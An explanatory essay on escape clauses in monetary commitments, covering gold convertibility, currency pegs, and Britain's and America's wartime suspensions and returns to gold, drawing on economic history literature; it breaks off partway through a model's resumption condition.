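# Escape clauses in binding monetary commitments, and whether superintelligent enforcement could have them

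## What is an escape clause in a monetary commitment?

An escape clause in a monetary commitment is a provision, or sometimes only a shared understanding, that lets a government or central bank set aside a promise about its money in stated circumstances. The promise usually concerns a price. A government on a gold standard promises to exchange its paper money for a fixed weight of gold, and one with an exchange-rate peg promises to hold its currency at a fixed rate against another. The classic circumstance is a major war. Britain stopped paying gold for its notes from 1797 to 1821 and again from 1914 to 1925, and the United States did so from 1862 to 1879. Both countries later returned to the old price, as they had promised, according to the economist Michael Bordo's entry on the gold standard at Econlib, an online economics library.

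Governments want escape clauses because credibility and flexibility conflict in a monetary promise. Credibility is the degree to which the public expects the government to keep its word. Flexibility is the ability to respond to a shock that the simple promise does not provide for. A clause adds some flexibility, but how much it reduces credibility is an open question. People would face the same problem if they ever gave an AI far more capable than any human the power to hold them to a commitment, even against their own later wishes. The long historical record of this problem comes from monetary commitments.

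### How a gold standard works

Convertibility is the promise to exchange paper money for gold, on demand, at a fixed price. When two countries both make this promise, it fixes the exchange rate between their currencies without anyone having to set it. The economist Lawrence Officer gives figures that show this in *Gold Standard*. Between 1925 and 1931, the Bank of England sold gold in a minimum amount of 400 ounces, for about £1,699. The same gold was worth about $8,269, so the parity, or official price of one currency in the other, was $4.867 to the pound.

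Ordinary traders kept the market close to that figure. Suppose an American importer owes £1,699 in London when the market price of a pound has risen to $5.00. Buying the pounds would cost $8,495. The importer can instead buy 400 ounces of gold for $8,269, ship it to London, and sell it there for £1,699. By Officer's estimates for those years, freight, insurance, interest and other costs came to about 0.6 percent, or $52. The total is $8,321, a little under $4.90 per pound, so nobody would keep paying $5.00 while both countries honoured their promises.

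The promise also limited what a government could do at home. If a treasury printed notes to pay its bills, people would soon exchange them for gold, and its reserve would shrink. By then, most money was a claim on gold like these notes. Officer reports that gold coin made up only about 10 percent of the money supply of the major countries in 1913. He calls the credibility of the fixed price the essence of a successful gold standard.

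Prices under gold were steady over long periods. Bordo puts average American inflation at 0.1 percent a year between 1880 and 1914, against 4.1 percent between 1946 and 2003. He also finds that output swung more widely under gold and that unemployment was higher, averaging 6.8 percent between 1879 and 1913 against 5.9 percent in the postwar period. Much else changed between those periods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gold. Bordo's explanation for the swings is that a government that must defend a gold price has little room to soften a slump.

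### How a peg works

Hong Kong runs a strict modern peg. Its monetary authority, the HKMA, promises banks that it will sell Hong Kong dollars at 7.75 to the US dollar and buy them at 7.85, and it holds enough US dollar assets to cover the whole monetary base (roughly, cash plus the balances that banks keep with it). HKMA's *How Does the LERS Work?* explains the mechanism. If the currency weakens to 7.85, a bank can exchange HK$785 million for US$100 million at the HKMA. This leaves fewer Hong Kong dollars in the banking system, so local interest rates rise. Higher rates make the currency more attractive to hold, and it moves back inside the band.

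That mechanism was close to operating on 13 October 2026, when the currency stood at 7.8475, a quarter of a Hong Kong cent from the limit, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong dollar nears weak end of trading band, HKMA intervention looms*. It had last touched 7.85 in the summer of 2025, when the authority intervened repeatedly.

The drawback of the arrangement is that Hong Kong has no interest-rate policy of its own, so a slump confined to Hong Kong would not bring a rate cut. When the US Federal Reserve held its rate steady later that month, the HKMA left its base rate at 4.25 percent. The Standard's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority leaves interest rates unchanged, tracking Fed move* describes the two policies as moving in lock-step.

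Other pegs have given governments more discretion. Members of the European Monetary System, which linked western European currencies before the euro, could change a parity in periods of stress. Such a change is called a realignment, and the freedom to make one is an escape clause.

### Why a government would want to bind itself

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best choice on the day it is announced but not when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a government promises 2 percent inflation, and unions and employers believe it and sign contracts for a 2 percent pay rise. The government could then let prices rise by 5 percent instead. Labour would be about 3 percent cheaper in real terms, so firms would hire more people. But unions can work this out too, so next time they ask for a rise that already allows for the surprise, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra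 jobs.

*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) bases its analysis on this story, with a surprise devaluation in place of the surprise inflation. The government in the model always wants more employment than the labour market delivers by itself, so its promises are hard to believe.

Bordo and Kydland (1992) stress in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that a government can have reason to break its promise even when it wants exactly what its citizens want and its goals don't change. A promise about next year influences what people do this year. Once they have acted, the government no longer has to consider that influence when it decides whether to keep the promise.

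Government debt has the same structure, and Bordo and Kydland think it was the main reason some countries stayed on gold for so long. They describe a 1977 model by Edward Prescott in which a government that cannot bind itself always defaults, because defaulting lets it avoid harmful taxes. Buyers foresee this and will pay nothing for its bonds, so the government has to balance its budget in every period, which is very hard during a war.

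### Unconditional rules, discretion and contingent rules

An unconditional rule prescribes the same conduct in all circumstances, such as exchanging currency for gold at a fixed price in both peace and war. Under discretion, the government decides afresh each time, taking as given whatever people have already done. A contingent rule prescribes different conduct in different circumstances, and the public knows in advance what it prescribes for each.

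Bordo and Kydland describe the wartime version with a variable, *z*, which equals 1 when the country is on gold and 0 when it is not. Under the unconditional rule, *z* is always 1. Under their contingent rule, *z* falls to 0 when a war starts and returns to 1 *d* years after the war ends, with the same *d* for every war. For example, if a war ran from 1850 to 1853 and *d* were four years, anyone holding paper money in 1851 could expect to exchange it for gold in 1857.

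In that example, the government would be using discretion if it saw in 1857 that resumption would require higher taxes or falling prices, and put it off. The temptation to do this is strongest if the public paid a high price for the war bonds because it expected to be repaid in gold on time. Bordo and Kydland count any deliberate departure from the rule as discretion, whatever the excuse.

At first, a suspension under a contingent rule looks just like the end of the gold standard. To tell the two apart, Bordo and Kydland suggest looking at official statements, parliamentary debates, how often the country suspends, and whether people behave as if they expect gold payments to resume. These tests are reasonable, but most take years to give an answer.

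In principle the best rule would list many contingencies, but with a long list outsiders can't tell whether the government is following the rule or making excuses. Bordo and Kydland therefore argue that a practical rule names only the most important contingency, though they accept that this sacrifices a little welfare compared with the ideal. For the gold standard that contingency was war. They add a possible second one, a temporary restriction on converting bank liabilities during a banking panic.

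The clause also has a cost for the government, even when everyone respects it. If people expect a war, they pay less for new government debt under the contingent rule than they would under an unconditional rule they believed. Bordo and Kydland presume that easier war finance outweighs this loss, but they do not measure it.

### Excusable default and repudiation

Grossman and Van Huyck (1988), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, distinguish excusable default from repudiation in lending to governments. In an excusable default, the government pays less than the face value in circumstances that both sides understood, when the loan was made, to allow it. Lenders have no grievance because they paid less for the debt to account for this possibility. Repudiation is a failure to pay that the understanding does not cover, and lenders punish it by ceasing to trust the government.

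A hypothetical loan illustrates what "priced in" means. A lender who can earn 5 percent safely considers lending 100 to a kingdom for a year. Both sides understand that the kingdom will pay only half of what it owes if war breaks out, and both put the chance of war at one in ten. To earn 5 percent on average, the lender must ask for about 110.5 in peacetime, because a 90 percent chance of receiving 110.5 and a 10 percent chance of receiving half that average out to about 105. The extra 5.5 is what the kingdom pays for its escape clause. If war comes and the lender receives only 55, it loses money, but it accepted that risk in return for the higher rate. The higher rate does not cover the risk that the kingdom will pay only 55 in a year of peace.

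Bordo and Kydland apply this to money. A banknote or bond issued during a suspension is a claim to gold at a later date, and people who knew about the wartime clause could allow for it. But the clause may exist only as an understanding, which is a weakness because two honest parties can remember it differently, and a government short of money has a strong incentive to interpret it in its own favor.

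### Four questions about any exit

Escape clauses differ mainly in which conditions allow a party to leave the commitment, who decides whether those conditions are met, what losses leaving causes and who bears them, and what obliges the party to return.

The trigger of an escape clause is the event or condition that permits exit from the commitment. War is a good trigger because everyone can see it and few governments would start one just to stop paying gold. A clause triggered by "serious economic difficulty" would work poorly, since governments nearly always face some difficulty. In Obstfeld's model, the trigger is an unusually large shock to employment, which is closer to what modern governments care about but much harder for outsiders to verify than a war.

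Whoever decides whether an escape clause applies often has both the best information and the strongest motive to misuse the clause. In 1797, for example, the government that allowed the Bank of England to stop redeeming its notes also needed money for a war. Obstfeld distinguishes rule-bound clauses, which apply only when a stated event occurs, whatever the policymaker wants, from discretionary clauses, which the policymaker may use at will, at a cost. He sees an obvious difficulty with rule-bound clauses, because if a government cannot bind itself to keep its exchange rate, it is unclear what would bind it to respect the limits of the clause.

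A penalty for leaving the commitment can substitute for a binding limit, because if it is large enough, a policymaker will leave only when the shock is severe. Obstfeld adds that the penalty has to fall on the policymaker personally, such as a loss of political standing or a salary cut that goes into the public budget. A loss spread over the whole society is not enough, because the policymaker still takes the public's expectations as given and ignores how a habit of leaving changes them.

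Bordo and Kydland offer several possible mechanisms for getting a government to return to the rule after suspending it. One is reputation, since a government that fails to resume will find lenders much warier if another war comes within living memory. Another is law. Before 1914, Sweden could change its gold-standard laws only by two identical parliamentary decisions with an election in between. Reputation seems the weaker safeguard when a government does not expect to borrow again. Some exits also end in a different promise from the original one. After a realignment, a country keeps defending a fixed exchange rate but at a new parity, and the public has to judge whether the change reflects new information or convenience.

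### Too easy and too hard

A country might peg its currency, the crown, at 10 to the dollar, with a clause that lets the finance minister move the rate to 12 whenever "economic conditions require". If savers put the chance of that at one in two each year, ten crowns that are worth a dollar today would be worth, on average, about 92 cents in a year's time. Savers would therefore want roughly 9 percent more interest on crowns than on dollars, and businesses would pay that rate even in years when the peg held. Higher interest rates would slow the economy, and the minister could cite the slowdown as a reason to devalue.

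If the clause can be invoked only for a war, which savers expect in one year out of fifty, the extra interest falls to about a third of one percent.

Now suppose the drafters instead require six months' notice and a three-quarters vote in parliament. An earthquake wrecks the main port. Exports stop, people rush to change crowns into dollars, and the central bank starts losing $1 billion a week from its $6 billion in reserves, which will run out in six weeks. The government stops selling dollars well before it could have invoked the clause, with no legal cover and no date for resuming sales. Lenders might well have accepted a devaluation after an earthquake if the terms had provided for one. Because the government has broken its promise instead, they charge a higher rate on the next loan.

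## How did Britain suspend gold in wartime and return to it?

Britain stopped gold payments during two great wars and returned to gold at the old price after each. Bordo and Kydland treat this as leading evidence for their thesis that the public understood the gold standard as a contingent rule, with an exit for major wars. Much of the British record fits the thesis, but the timing is harder to reconcile with it, because people could not know after either war how long the return would take.

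### The rule and the price of war debt

In Bordo and Kydland's notation, war *i* starts at date *h<sub>i</sub>* and ends at date *e<sub>i</sub>*. The country is off gold (*z<sub>t</sub>* = 0) when date *t* falls between *h<sub>i</sub>* and *e<sub>i</sub>* + *d* for any war, and on gold (*z<sub>t</sub>* = 1) at all other times. The delay *d* is the same after every war and gives the government time to bring prices back down.

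Suspending gold payments helps a government pay for a war because it removes the limit that convertibility puts on new notes. The Bank of England bought bills from the Treasury with new notes, and once gold payments stopped, it could lend this way without running out of gold.

The Treasury also had to sell bonds to the public, and here the promise to return mattered more. The price today of a bond that promises £1 next year is

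*q* = (1 − δ) / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the one-year interest rate and δ is the share of the payment that buyers expect to lose, for example through inflation. Suppose *r* is 5 percent and a war is under way. Buyers who trust the government to restore the old gold price might expect to lose 10 percent, and would pay about £86 for a promise of £100. Buyers who doubt it might expect to lose 40 percent and would pay £57. To raise £10 million, the government would have to promise £11.7 million to the first group and £17.5 million to the second.

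The formula also explains why the prospect of war lowers the price of debt before any war starts. Suppose buyers see one chance in three of a war before the bond matures, and expect to lose 10 percent if it comes. Their expected loss is about 3.3 percent, so the bond's price falls from £95.2 to £92.1. Under an unconditional rule that everyone believed, the price would stay at £95.2.

### The suspension of 1797

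In 1717 Isaac Newton, then Master of the Mint, fixed the pound's price in gold at £3 17s 10½d an ounce (about £3.89), as Antipa notes in *How Fiscal Policy Affects Prices* (2016). Short interruptions followed, but the first long one came during the wars with France that began in 1793.

William Pitt, the prime minister, paid for the first years of the war mainly by borrowing, because he assumed it would soon be over. *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)* (Antipa and Chamley, 2017) describes the crisis that came as the war went on. In February 1797, rumours of a French invasion set off a run on some of the country banks, which turned to the Bank of England for gold. On Sunday 26 February the Bank told Pitt that it had lost nearly £1 million in coin and bullion in a week. It had £1.3 million left, against about £10 million of notes. The government released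 the Bank from its duty to redeem its notes in gold, and announced the decision the next day.

The public took the news calmly. The price of the 3 percent consol, a perpetual government bond that paid £3 a year, rose from 50½ to 52½. Bankers and merchants around the country declared that they would accept the Bank's notes, and its gold reserve began to recover almost at once.

The original order recommended returning to gold by 24 June 1797, four months later. The Bank soon wanted to resume, but Pitt refused. Antipa and Chamley think he was right, because another run would have led to another suspension, and a stable arrangement was better than a series of emergencies. Parliament formalized the suspension in November and later extended it several times.

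The Treaty of Amiens brought peace in 1802. The Bank again signalled that it was ready to pay in gold, but according to Antipa the government twice urged Parliament to extend the suspension, and war resumed in May 1803. That December, Parliament finally specified in law that the suspension would end six months after the ratification of a definitive peace treaty, which set Bordo and Kydland's *d* at half a year.

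In the last phase of the war the Treasury borrowed heavily from the Bank. Antipa and Chamley found in the Bank's archives that its purchases of Exchequer bills, the government's main short-term debt, averaged £16.5 million between 1812 and 1815, compared with about £4 million in the war years before 1810. The Bank could hardly have lent that much while its notes were payable in gold.

### The Bullion Report and the premium on gold

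During the suspension, people could still buy gold in the market with paper pounds. The premium of the market price over the old official price measured how far the notes had fallen in value. It rarely passed 10 percent before 1809, but by mid-1813 it had reached 45 percent, so an ounce of gold cost about £5.65 in notes.

The rise prompted an official inquiry, which produced the Bullion Report of 1810. The committee blamed the Bank for issuing too many notes, while the Bank blamed causes outside its control, such as wartime payments abroad. The committee recommended returning to the old parity in two years, even if the war was still going on, which would have ended the use of the escape clause during the war. The government opposed resuming gold payments in wartime, and the suspension continued.

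Ministers had the obvious defence that the country was at war and the suspension was meant for wars, but they instead disputed that the notes had lost value at all. Bordo and Kydland argue that ministers avoided pleading the cost of the war because they feared it would weaken confidence in the paper pound, and take this as a sign that the government wanted to protect its promise. But the episode also counts somewhat against their thesis, because ministers would have risked little by invoking a wartime clause that the public fully understood and accepted.

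Antipa used the premium to work out which events changed people's confidence in the promise. A statistical procedure identified the dates when the average premium shifted abruptly, without using a list of events. Antipa then searched newspapers and the Bank's ledgers for news that had reached London around those dates.

| Date of shift | News in London | Premium on gold |
|---|---|---|
| November 1808 | French victory at Burgos opens central Spain | 16% |
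| February 1811 | French victory at Gebora opens the route to Portugal | 28% |
| August 1812 | The United States decides to go on fighting Britain | 35% |
| June 1814 | First Treaty of Paris | 16% |
| March 1815 | Napoleon returns from Elba | 38% |
| June 1815 | Waterloo | 24% |
| September 1815 | Allies demand a new treaty with reparations | 14% |
| April 1816 | Government puts off the return by two years | 5% |
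| November 1817 | Unrest at home and more short-term government debt | 9% |
| May 1819 | Parliament settles the terms of the return | 2% |

The jump in March 1815 is the most informative. The premium on gold more than doubled before the government had spent anything on a new campaign, so a larger supply of notes cannot explain it. People seem to have been judging whether another war would leave Britain too deeply in debt to restore the old gold price. Government bond yields moved on similar news, which gives this reading some support.

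Some of the matches are less convincing. When several events matched the same date, Antipa kept the one that newspapers mentioned most. In April 1816 the premium fell although the government had just postponed the return, and Antipa attributes the fall to that year's currency reform, which made gold the sole standard. That may be correct, but good news is easy to find once one knows that the premium fell. One also cannot tell from the premium whether people doubted that Britain would return to gold or were unsure only about when.

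### From Waterloo to Peel's Act

After Waterloo, Britain owed 226 percent of its annual output. The law of 1803 required gold payments to resume within six months of a definitive peace, but Parliament moved the date to July 1816, then July 1818, then July 1819. Bordo and Kydland report that the Bank of England requested these postponements, citing unfavourable exchange rates. They also cite the historian Larry Neal's view that the Bank feared losing its gold as foreign capital returned to the continent.

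The Bank's directors also argued that they could not resume until the government repaid much of what it owed them. This argument had some force, since the Bank's holdings of public debt grew by another 40 percent between early 1816 and August 1818. But the directors also had financial reasons to accept delay. The Bank earned a fee of £450 for every million pounds of public debt it managed, and its share price, measured in gold, almost tripled between the suspension and November 1817. Still, the Bank had been more willing than the government to resume in 1797 and 1802, so profit is at most part of the explanation.

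In July 1819 Parliament passed Peel's Act, which set a schedule for the return to gold. From February 1820 the Bank had to pay gold for its notes at a price that approached the old parity in steps, with full payment on demand by 1 May 1823. It could move faster, but it could not reverse a step. A separate act required the government to repay £10 million to the Bank and forbade the Bank to lend to the government for more than three months without Parliament's approval. The Bank began full payment at the old parity on 1 May 1821, two years before the deadline.

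The return to gold required British prices to fall, and the deflation came on top of a postwar slump. Unemployment rose from 5 to 17 percent in 1816, though demobilisation and the end of military orders account for much of that. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers wanted a pound with less gold in it, which would have required a smaller fall in prices.

Creditors stood to gain from the return to the old parity. Someone who lent the government £100 in notes in mid-1813 gave up money worth about £69 in gold at the official price. If the government repaid the £100 after the return, the lender got the full £100 in gold, plus any interest.

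Antipa and Chamley argue that this largely explains why Parliament chose the old parity. Only about 1.5 percent of the population was registered to vote. The government issued its main bonds in amounts of at least £100, when a farm labourer earned about £39 a year. People who could vote and sit in Parliament therefore often owned the debt, while those who lost their jobs had no vote, and the government suppressed their protests. Bordo and Kydland accept in a note that the narrow franchise helped hold back supporters of a cheaper pound.

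This is a serious rival to their thesis, because it suggests that Parliament kept the promise to benefit its own members and voters rather than out of respect for a rule. The difference may not have mattered much to a wartime lender, though, because a parliament full of bondholders was a good reason to expect repayment in gold.

### Taxes, borrowing and the printing press

Britain's return to gold in 1821 shows that it eventually kept its promise, but not whether the promise restrained the government during the 24 years when it could have printed money freely. For evidence on this, Bordo and Kydland rely on work by Bordo and the economic historian Eugene White.

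Bordo and White (1990), in *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars*, ask why Britain left gold while France kept a metallic standard throughout the wars, even though Britain had much better credit. They argue that lenders trusted Britain to repay and to restore gold payments, so it could borrow heavily at fairly low interest and let its currency float. France had ruined its credit before and during the Revolution and had recently suffered a hyperinflation, so Napoleon's government had to rely on taxes and could not risk frightening people with paper money.

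They then tested how Britain spread the cost of its wars over time. A government that practises tax smoothing keeps tax rates roughly steady, borrows in wartime and repays in peacetime. Because the tax rate already allows for the spending the government expects, it should change only when something unexpected happens. Past tax rates then don't help predict whether the next change will be up or down, a pattern statisticians call a random walk.

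Revenue smoothing applies the same idea to both taxes and seigniorage, the revenue a government gets from issuing money. A government without a monetary commitment would use both sources, and would tend to raise inflation along with taxes when it needed more revenue.

In the published version of *A Tale of Two Currencies*, Bordo and White (1991) compared the ratio of British tax receipts to commodity output in each year from 1715 to 1815 with the previous year's ratio. The estimated coefficient was 0.93, close to the value of 1 expected for a random walk. The test statistic was −0.948, and only a value below −3.45 would have ruled out a random walk, so the data are consistent with tax smoothing. Bordo and White did not find revenue smoothing, and Bordo and Kydland conclude that the commitment to resume stopped the government from behaving as it would have with a permanent paper currency.

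The statistical evidence for this is not strong. Bordo and White say such tests have low power, so they may fail to rule out a random walk even when the series is something else. Their data also cover a whole century, most of it before the suspension. Antipa and Chamley hold that Britain abandoned tax smoothing in 1799, when Pitt introduced the country's first income tax, and did not return to it during the war. By Bordo and Kydland's figures, taxes paid for 58 percent of wartime spending between 1793 and 1815.

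The finding on seigniorage is better supported. Bonds paid for 40.5 percent of the war, and new high-powered money (cash and the balances that banks keep with the central bank) paid for only 1.5 percent. The second figure is a lower bound, because commercial banks also helped to finance the government, but it is still small for a country with no gold constraint. The promise may not be the whole reason, because a government that could collect so much in taxes had less need to print money.

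Price data weakly support the same conclusion. Inflation in one year of the suspension did little to predict inflation in the next, as one would expect if people thought prices would eventually come down again. Bordo and Kydland call this evidence only suggestive because these tests also have low power.

### Was the delay part of the rule?

Bordo and Kydland describe the postponements after 1815 as discretionary policy and think each one gave the public a bad signal about the government's intentions. The law had set *d* at six months, but almost six years passed between Waterloo and the full return. They mention the possible defence that the war did not really end until 1818, when France had paid its reparations and the Allies ended their occupation. Even by that count, the return took more than two years.

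A lender in 1812 could therefore reasonably guess the price at which Britain would resume gold payments, but not the date. The date matters because a government that can always postpone it can abandon its promise without saying so. In the spring of 1816, some of the Bank's shareholders said they worried that it would never pay in gold again, which seems to conflict with Bordo and Kydland's statement that there was little discussion of that possibility.

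They answer that Britain did return to gold at the old price, at considerable cost, and that this suggests observing the rule mattered most. This is a fair judgment of the outcome, but it would have done little to help someone in 1817 decide whether the suspension was still temporary.

*The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy* (Newby, 2009) builds a model around this objection. War forces the central bank off gold, but after the war the bank must choose whether to return. Newby treats the suspension as an excusable default. Staying off gold in peacetime would be a second default with no excuse, and Newby uses the model to examine when the central bank will avoid it.

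In the model, the central bank is again tempted to create surprise inflation, which raises output because firms and workers fix wages in advance. It resists because people accept notes only if they expect to exchange them for gold some day. If the bank breaks its plan to resume gold payments even once, people permanently stop trusting paper, and the economy has to rely on gold coins, a less efficient form of money.

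The central bank returns to gold if the long-run benefit of a trusted paper currency exceeds the one-time loss from adjustment. Suppose that adjustment lowers welfare by 10 units, and that an economy with trusted notes has 1 unit more welfare a year than one with coins alone. If the central bank discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a permanent gain of 1 unit a year is worth 20 today, so it will return to gold. If the yearly gain is only 0.4, it is worth 8 today, and the central bank will not keep its promise to return.

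Newby's account fits the British dates better than a fixed *d* does, because a plan to resume at some future time can still hold if resumption is postponed. But it doesn't predict when a country will return. The punishment is also extreme, and it depends on people refusing ever again to use paper that they cannot exchange for gold. People today readily use such paper. If the public of 1819 had been equally willing, the central bank in the model would have had much less reason to accept deflation.

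### The First World War and the return of 1925

Britain kept the gold price unchanged from 1821 to 1914, although the Treasury allowed the Bank to issue more notes than the law permitted in the banking crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866. The First World War brought the second long departure from gold. Britain remained formally on gold until March 1919, but in practice the authorities prevented people from converting notes into gold and held the pound close to its old rate against the dollar. In Bordo and Kydland's notation, *z* was already 0 in practice while it was still legally 1.

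Britain also relied much more on borrowing than it had against Napoleon. Bonds paid for 64.4 percent of the cost of the war, taxes for only 31.8 percent, and new high-powered money for 3.8 percent. Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's successful return to gold in 1821 may have been one reason lenders were so willing.

They offer this as a possibility and do not test it. The financing shares are consistent with it, but they are weak evidence because so much had changed in a century. Bordo and Kydland's own account of reputation relies on people who remember the previous war, and no one trading bonds in 1914 had done so in 1821. If reputation did help, the 93 years of unbroken gold payments probably contributed more than the return to gold. The American case does not support the idea. The United States had also returned to gold at the old price after issuing paper money in its Civil War,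 yet it did not pay for a larger share of the First World War with debt and new money than it had of the Civil War.

The influence of 1821 on the second return is easier to see. In 1918 the Cunliffe Report, written by an official committee, recommended that Britain go back immediately to the old parity of $4.867. The Bank of England began to push prices down in early 1920, and by December 1922 the pound was close to parity. Then Germany refused to pay reparations, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and the British government delayed the return. By the end of 1924 the pound was close to parity again. Winston Churchill, as chancellor of the exchequer, announced the return to gold on 28 April 1925.

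Bordo and Kydland count this as evidence of commitment, because Britain accepted a painful deflation to restore the old price of gold. But the timing again depended on events. Britain's wait for calm on the continent in 1923 looks much like its wait for better exchange rates in 1816. Churchill's speech came almost six and a half years after the armistice, a delay close to the one after Waterloo.

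Labour and industry groups protested against the deflation, but most did not object to the old parity. The economist John Maynard Keynes was its main opponent. If, for example, British prices had risen 10 percent more than American prices since the war began, the old exchange rate would make British exports 10 percent too expensive. Wages and prices would then have to fall by about that much, and workers who resisted a pay cut might lose their jobs. A lower parity would avoid this, but holders of war debt would receive less gold than the old promise implied.

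Supporters of the old parity argued that Britain had to maintain its credibility, chiefly to preserve London's leading position in international finance. It is less clear whether currency traders had counted on the return. Bordo and Kydland cite a 1990 study by Smith and Smith, which attributes the pound's rise before April 1925 to fundamentals such as tight monetary policy rather than to expectations of a return to gold. Traders may have assumed all along that Britain would return, in which case no new expectation would have pushed the pound up. Or they may have given the promise little weight until policy was tight enough to make it plausible.

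Antipa and Chamley are much more critical of what Britain learned from its first return. In their view, the people who suffered from the return of 1821 had so little political voice that later generations wrongly thought it had been easy. They argue that this belief encouraged the second return, which prolonged and worsened the Great Depression.

Britain abandoned gold in 1931, in peacetime, and this time did not return to it. The restored gold standard had serious faults that a British decision about parity could not have fixed, including poor cooperation between its leading members and American and French policies that forced deflation on other countries. The contingent rule did not excuse the exit, because there was no war and this was not a brief restriction to calm a banking panic. The rule named only the most important emergency of the nineteenth century and made no provision for a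 worldwide depression.

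## Why did some countries return to gold and others not?

Governments that stopped paying gold or silver for their notes went back to the old price more often than not. Newby, drawing on surveys by Bordo, Kydland and Schwartz, counts 38 suspensions in 21 countries before the Second World War. The government resumed payment without devaluing after 24 of them, and either devalued before resuming or never resumed after the other 14.

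From these totals alone, a lender would estimate the chance of a return to gold at the old price at about 63 percent. The totals count a suspension of a few months the same as one of 17 years. The lender would also want to know which governments were likely to return. The United States did so after its Civil War, but only after a political fight that the supporters of gold could have lost.

### The greenback period

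From 1837 the United States promised gold at $20.67 an ounce. When the Civil War began in 1861, the federal government planned to pay for it with taxes and loans, but within a year it was also printing notes called greenbacks. The Legal Tender Acts, which authorized the notes, were passed on the presumption that they would one day be convertible into gold, but set no date or terms. By Bordo and Kydland's figures, new high-powered money paid for 18 percent of the war, compared with 1.5 percent of Britain's wars with France.

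To return to the old price of gold, the government had to make paper dollars scarcer relative to the goods they bought. Suppose an ounce of gold cost $28 in greenbacks, so that a paper dollar was worth about 74 cents in gold. The government could withdraw notes, which would push prices down quickly, or leave the number of notes alone and wait for the economy to grow. If growth lowered prices by 4 percent a year, and the price of gold fell with them, a paper dollar would be worth a full dollar in gold after seven to eight years.

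Congress first tried withdrawing greenbacks from circulation, and the Contraction Act of April 1866 provided for the Treasury to retire a limited quantity. Bordo and Kydland read the act as a clear statement that the government meant to return to gold at the prewar price. Prices fell over the next two years, the public protested, and Congress repealed the act in February 1868.

The "hard-money" side wanted to resume gold payments soon. Its "soft-money" opponents disagreed among themselves. Some wanted no gold standard, and some wanted one with a dollar worth less gold. Others would have kept the promise to return to the old price and disagreed with the hard-money side only about timing. They wanted to wait until the economy had grown enough to support the existing stock of notes at that price.

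Each side had some success over the next few years. The Public Credit Act of March 1869 guaranteed that the government would pay the principal of its bonds in gold, so a weak paper dollar no longer made this debt cheaper to repay. When a greenback was worth 75 cents in gold, for example, a gold debt of $100 cost the Treasury $133 in greenbacks. The Supreme Court declared the Legal Tender Acts unconstitutional in February 1870 but reversed itself in May 1871. In 1873 the government put $26 million of retired greenbacks back into circulation.

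An outgoing Republican majority in Congress finally set a date in the Resumption Act of 1875. Gold payments were to begin on 1 January 1879, and the Treasury began building a gold reserve and retiring greenbacks. The presidential election of 1876 then put the date in doubt. Peter Cooper of the Greenback party opposed resumption outright, the Democrat Samuel Tilden leaned towards soft money, and the Republican Rutherford Hayes favoured hard money. Hayes won by one electoral vote. Bordo and Kydland cite the historian Irwin Unger's view that a Tilden victory might have changed the date but would not have prevented the return to gold.

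The Treasury resumed gold payments on the appointed day at $20.67 an ounce, almost 14 years after the end of the war. Britain had taken less than half as long after Waterloo. Bordo and Kydland accept that much of this period looks like discretion, since Congress kept changing course and no fixed delay governed the return. They argue from bond prices that the public nevertheless expected a return to gold.

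### What bondholders expected

During the suspension, some American bonds paid in gold and others in greenbacks. The difference in yield between them shows what investors expected to happen to the greenback. Suppose a gold bond yielded 6 percent and a similar greenback bond yielded 4 percent. Investors would accept the lower yield only if they expected greenbacks to gain about 2 percent a year against gold. If they had expected the government to abandon gold for good and print more notes, they would have demanded a higher yield on the greenback bond.

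Greenback bonds had a lower yield than gold bonds. Bordo and Kydland report calculations by the economist Charles Calomiris for each half-year from January 1869 to December 1878. To measure the greenback's expected appreciation, he took the yield gap in each period and subtracted the gap that remained in late 1878, when gold payments were about to begin and the greenback had little further to rise. He then compared this measure with the average rate at which the greenback actually rose from each period to 1881.

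Calomiris defined the forecast error as expected minus actual appreciation, and it was near zero in most periods. The exceptions were the first half of 1869 (1.53) and the first half of 1876 (−1.46). In early 1869 investors expected a faster rise than they got, which makes sense just after Congress had guaranteed bond principal in gold. In early 1876 they expected a slower rise than they got, which fits their worry about the coming election. Bordo and Kydland link the errors to the same two events, but the dates of the errors are more informative than their signs because they call the 1869 figure a positive surprise, which would normally mean the greenback did better than expected.

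These results are good evidence that bondholders in the 1870s expected the greenback to return to its old value, and they indicate roughly how fast. They do not cover the war years, when the government issued the notes. For those years, Bordo and Kydland rely on a 1972 study by Richard Roll, who also found a yield gap that implied bondholders expected the greenback to rise.

The reason for investors' confidence is less clear. Calomiris disputed the best-known account of the period, by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in which the money supply determined prices and prices determined the exchange rate. He argued that the greenback's value responded to expectations about resumption and the government's budget. On this view, investors may have expected a return to gold because they could see that taxes would be high enough to retire the notes. If so, they were relying on the budget rather than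 on a wartime rule, and would have had less confidence in a government that made the same promise but ran a large deficit.

### When is it worth returning?

Newby's model fitted the British delays better than a fixed timetable did, and it specifies more exactly when a government will keep a promise like the American one. In peacetime, the central bank in the model converts notes into gold and keeps its gold reserve at a constant share of the notes. Both rules are necessary. A bank with £4 million of gold and a 40 percent reserve can issue £10 million of notes. If it lets the reserve slip to 20 percent, it can issue £20 million at the same gold price, and prices will jump above the level workers assumed when they agreed their wages.

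When war breaks out without warning, new gold stops coming in and people rush to exchange their notes for the gold in the bank. If the bank kept paying, the supply of notes would shrink and prices would fall, leaving wages too high for firms to employe everyone. The bank suspends payment to prevent this.

During the war, the bank lends newly printed notes to firms and the government. People accept the notes partly because they prefer this to turning their own gold into coin.

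When the war ends, the bank must choose whether to return to gold at the old price. To return, it has to withdraw the extra notes until its reserve is back to the old share of notes in circulation. If notes doubled during the war, they must now fall by half. Prices drop below the level people expected when they set wages, and output falls for as long as the adjustment lasts. The bank could instead print even more notes and create one last boom.

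That boom would permanently destroy the public's trust in the bank's paper money. People would use coins instead, which wear out and cost money to mint, and without notes the bank would have nothing to lend.

The bank returns to gold if the years of adjustment, followed by a permanent gold standard, are worth at least as much as one boom followed by permanent use of coin. When adjustment takes a single period, Newby's condition becomes

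*U*<sub>adj</sub> + [β / (1 − β)] *U*<sub>gold</sub> ≥ *U*<sub>boom</sub> + [β / (1 − β)] *U*<sub>coin</sub>

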